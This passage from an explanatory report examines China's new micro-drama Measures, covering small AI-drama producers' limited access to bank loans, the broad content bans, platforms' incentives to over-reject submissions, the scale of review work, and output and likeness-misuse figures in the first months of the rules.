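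Small producers also have to keep records of faces and voices, and may need to satisfy several platforms with different standards. Few of them can get the new bank loans for micro-dramas. 中国证券报 (2026) reported that one branch of the state bank ICBC in Xi'an lends to local companies with average annual sales of 10 million yuan over two years and, as a rule, a recent place in the top 30 of an industry chart. Hai Niu earns 20,000 to 30,000 yuan from each of his AI dramas, far too little to qualify.

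Censorship is a more basic objection to the rules. The Measures list 11 kinds of banned content, some specific and others very broad, such as disparaging traditional culture or promoting the worship of money. Caixin's *China Proposes New Rules for Booming Micro-Drama Industry* (2026) highlighted the ban on money worship when the draft appeared. Many micro-dramas are about a despised hero who turns out to be rich or powerful, and a reviewer could treat that plot as harmless fun or as a violation. *Tighter Control Over Micro Drama Industry in China* (He, 2025) had already warned that rigid rules might limit creative freedom.

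Leaving class three to the platforms doesn't remove this problem. A platform can get into trouble for showing a banned drama but loses almost nothing by rejecting one of the 2,000 that arrive each day, so its reviewers have good reason to be cautious. The articles on platform review also don't require the platform to give the producer written reasons for a rejection, which officials must do for a class-one drama.

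If 2,000 new titles a day each ran for two hours, watching them all once would take 4,000 hours, or about 670 people viewing for six hours a day. Many AI titles are shorter, and software can do some of the checking. ByteDance could afford that many reviewers, but a small app carrying the same titles would struggle. Even with enough reviewers, some problems would be hard to catch. A reviewer can easily spot nudity, but has little chance of recognising an unknown model's face or a plot copied from one of several hundred thousand other dramas.

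Output did not fall in the first month of the rules. The NRTA's totals imply about 2,000 releases a day in September, against an average of about 1,770 from January to August. The effect on the misuse of likenesses is harder to judge. Hongguo's count of nearly 44,000 suspected works runs to the end of October, but it includes cases from before the Measures took effect, and Hongguo was assessing its own performance.
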